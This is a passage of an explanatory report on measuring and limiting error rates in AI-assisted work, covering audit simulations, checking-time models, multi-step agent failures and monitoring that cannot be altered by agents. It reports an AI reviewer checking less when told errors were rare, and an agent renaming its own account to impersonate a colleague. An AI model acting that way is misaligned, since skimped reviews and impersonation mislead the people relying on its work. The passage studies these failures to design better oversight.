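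The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. Staff therefore correct 64% of detectable errors, the same share as the 640 of 1,000 faults in the running example. But some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, the AI has nothing to compare with the stated income. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI cannot detect unreported or withheld information, or false information from third parties such as employers.

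These invisible errors matter more in some states than in others. In California, AI flags alone quickly bring the rate below 6%, while risk-based review needs about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, AI flags alone never bring it below 6%, because the AI runs out of errors it can detect. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, AI flags alone bring 19 below it, risk-based review brings 25 and the two combined bring 26. When Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions about which errors the AI can detect, the number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone brought below 6% ranged from 14 to 27.

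Where both approaches reach the target, risk-based review typically takes about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination. Part of this difference comes from the assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The combination still took less time in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these numbers, but the study did not test a real AI system on real cases.

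The error records in the simulation come from random audits. States together review about 50,000 cases a year, and the federal government reviews about half of those again, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*. The second review serves the same purpose as measuring the auditors' 70% detection rate in the running example.

### How long to check

The auditors' detection rate also depends on how much time they spend. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an output contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

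1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault. If an undetected fault costs c minutes of work later and repairing a detected one costs R minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above κ/(c−R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this break-even rate is 0.85%.

Above the break-even rate, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the break-even rate. That is 12.3 minutes per output at an error rate of 10%, and 0.8 minutes at 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of outputs are still faulty after checking. In this model, a better AI system saves checking time but does not reduce the number of faults that get through until it is good enough to need no checking.

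Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that contained nine financial figures from company reports, and each lookup let it compare one line with the source. With 25 faulty briefs at each setting, it caught:

| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The model's formula never reaches 100%, but nine lookups cover every figure in the brief. The model also predicts that the reviewer will adjust its effort gradually, but when the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose the number of lookups, it made either none or all nine in 96% of reviews.

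How much the reviewer checked depended on what Lijo told it. In another test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt stated this rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified only reduced that to 17.5%. The reviewer missed errors only when it had not looked up the relevant line. The test covers one AI model whose prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so people may behave differently.

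### Work in many steps

An AI agent may take many steps to complete a task, and one fault can spoil the result. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 69 steps, the chance falls below one half.

Real chains of work can succeed much more often than this formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that require a series of requests to online services. The models succeeded on 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, leaving out chains that no model passed. Multiplying the success rates of the subtasks predicts about 41% for the chains. One likely reason for the difference is that few subtasks depended on earlier ones, so an agent could often reach the goal without completing all 20. A successful run typically made only 14 requests.

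Errors also tend to follow one another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in step-by-step reasoning, models made an error in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and in 8.9% after a wrong one. It treats these figures as a diagnosis, not as a correction to its own bound. Compared with independent errors at the same average rate, clustering this strong only slightly raises the chance that 20 steps contain no error, from 51% to 53%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law.

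For this reason, a team can infer little about faulty tasks from a bound on faulty steps. Suppose the 9,360 outputs accepted before the audit in the running example are the steps of 468 tasks with 20 steps each. If the 360 faults are independent, about 54% of tasks contain at least one. If they cluster as tightly as possible, they affect only 18 tasks, or 4%. If no two are in the same task, they affect 360 tasks, or 77%. A team that cares about whole tasks should therefore sample and audit whole tasks.

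Checks during the work can also catch faults before they spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Half of the original faults appeared within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An independent checker that read this evidence during the run might have prevented many of the failures, though the study did not test one.

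### Harm and reversibility

How many faults a team can tolerate depends on how much time each one wastes. In Lijo's model, with the same values for κ and R, checking breaks even at an error rate of 10% if a missed fault wastes one hour, 0.85% if it wastes ten and 0.08% if it wastes a hundred. The 8,750 unflagged outputs have an error rate of 2.3%, so checking all of them is worthwhile if a missed fault wastes ten hours but not if it wastes one. At ten hours per fault, spending five minutes on each output would take about 730 hours and save about 1,240.

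Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and point out that a few failures can do most of the harm. Suppose 350 of the 360 faults in the accepted outputs lose people one hour each and the other 10 lose them 1,000 hours each. Those 10 account for 97% of the hours lost. Some published measures account for differences in severity. The SNAP error rate counts dollars, and Pinterest's rate counts how many times people saw the content.

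Audits are a poor way to rule out rare, severe faults. Even if the auditors found none among the 1,750 unflagged outputs they examined, the 95% upper bound on their rate, assuming 70% detection, would be about 0.24%, or 21 of the 8,750. At 1,000 hours each, 21 severe faults would take more time than all the other faults in the example combined.

The alternative is to limit the harm a fault can do. A team can release a code change to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks, but it can't do this with a sent message or a payment. Pan and colleagues recommend checking each action before it affects the outside world, using an independent control that the agent cannot alter, and having a human confirm riskier actions.

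Undoing the agent's own work is often not enough. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. Going back to the state before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

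### When a bound expires

The limit of 3.1% applies to the 8,750 outputs from which the team drew its sample. It applies to next month's outputs only if the work and the checking stay the same. Pan and colleagues recommend new tests when the documents a system consults change, and after each change the system makes to itself.

In simulations, Ameur and colleagues used one set of judge error rates to correct the success rates an AI judge gave four agents, although the judge erred more on some kinds of work than on others. The corrected rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. When humans audited a random sample of each agent's own work, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

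A small continuous audit can show when a full one is due. Suppose auditors examine 100 random unflagged outputs each week. At the current hidden error rate of 2.3%, they find an average of 1.6 faults. If the hidden rate triples, they find an average of 4.8. A rule that calls for a full audit whenever they find five or more would give a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. It would detect the tripling in the first week about half the time, and within three weeks almost 90% of the time. A smaller increase would take longer to detect.

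If the team plans to act as soon as the weekly results look good enough, it needs a different kind of bound. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. They propose a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that is valid however often the team looks and whenever it stops. It contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the audits, but its intervals were wider. The method assumes that the agent does not change, so the team has to start a new sequence after every update.
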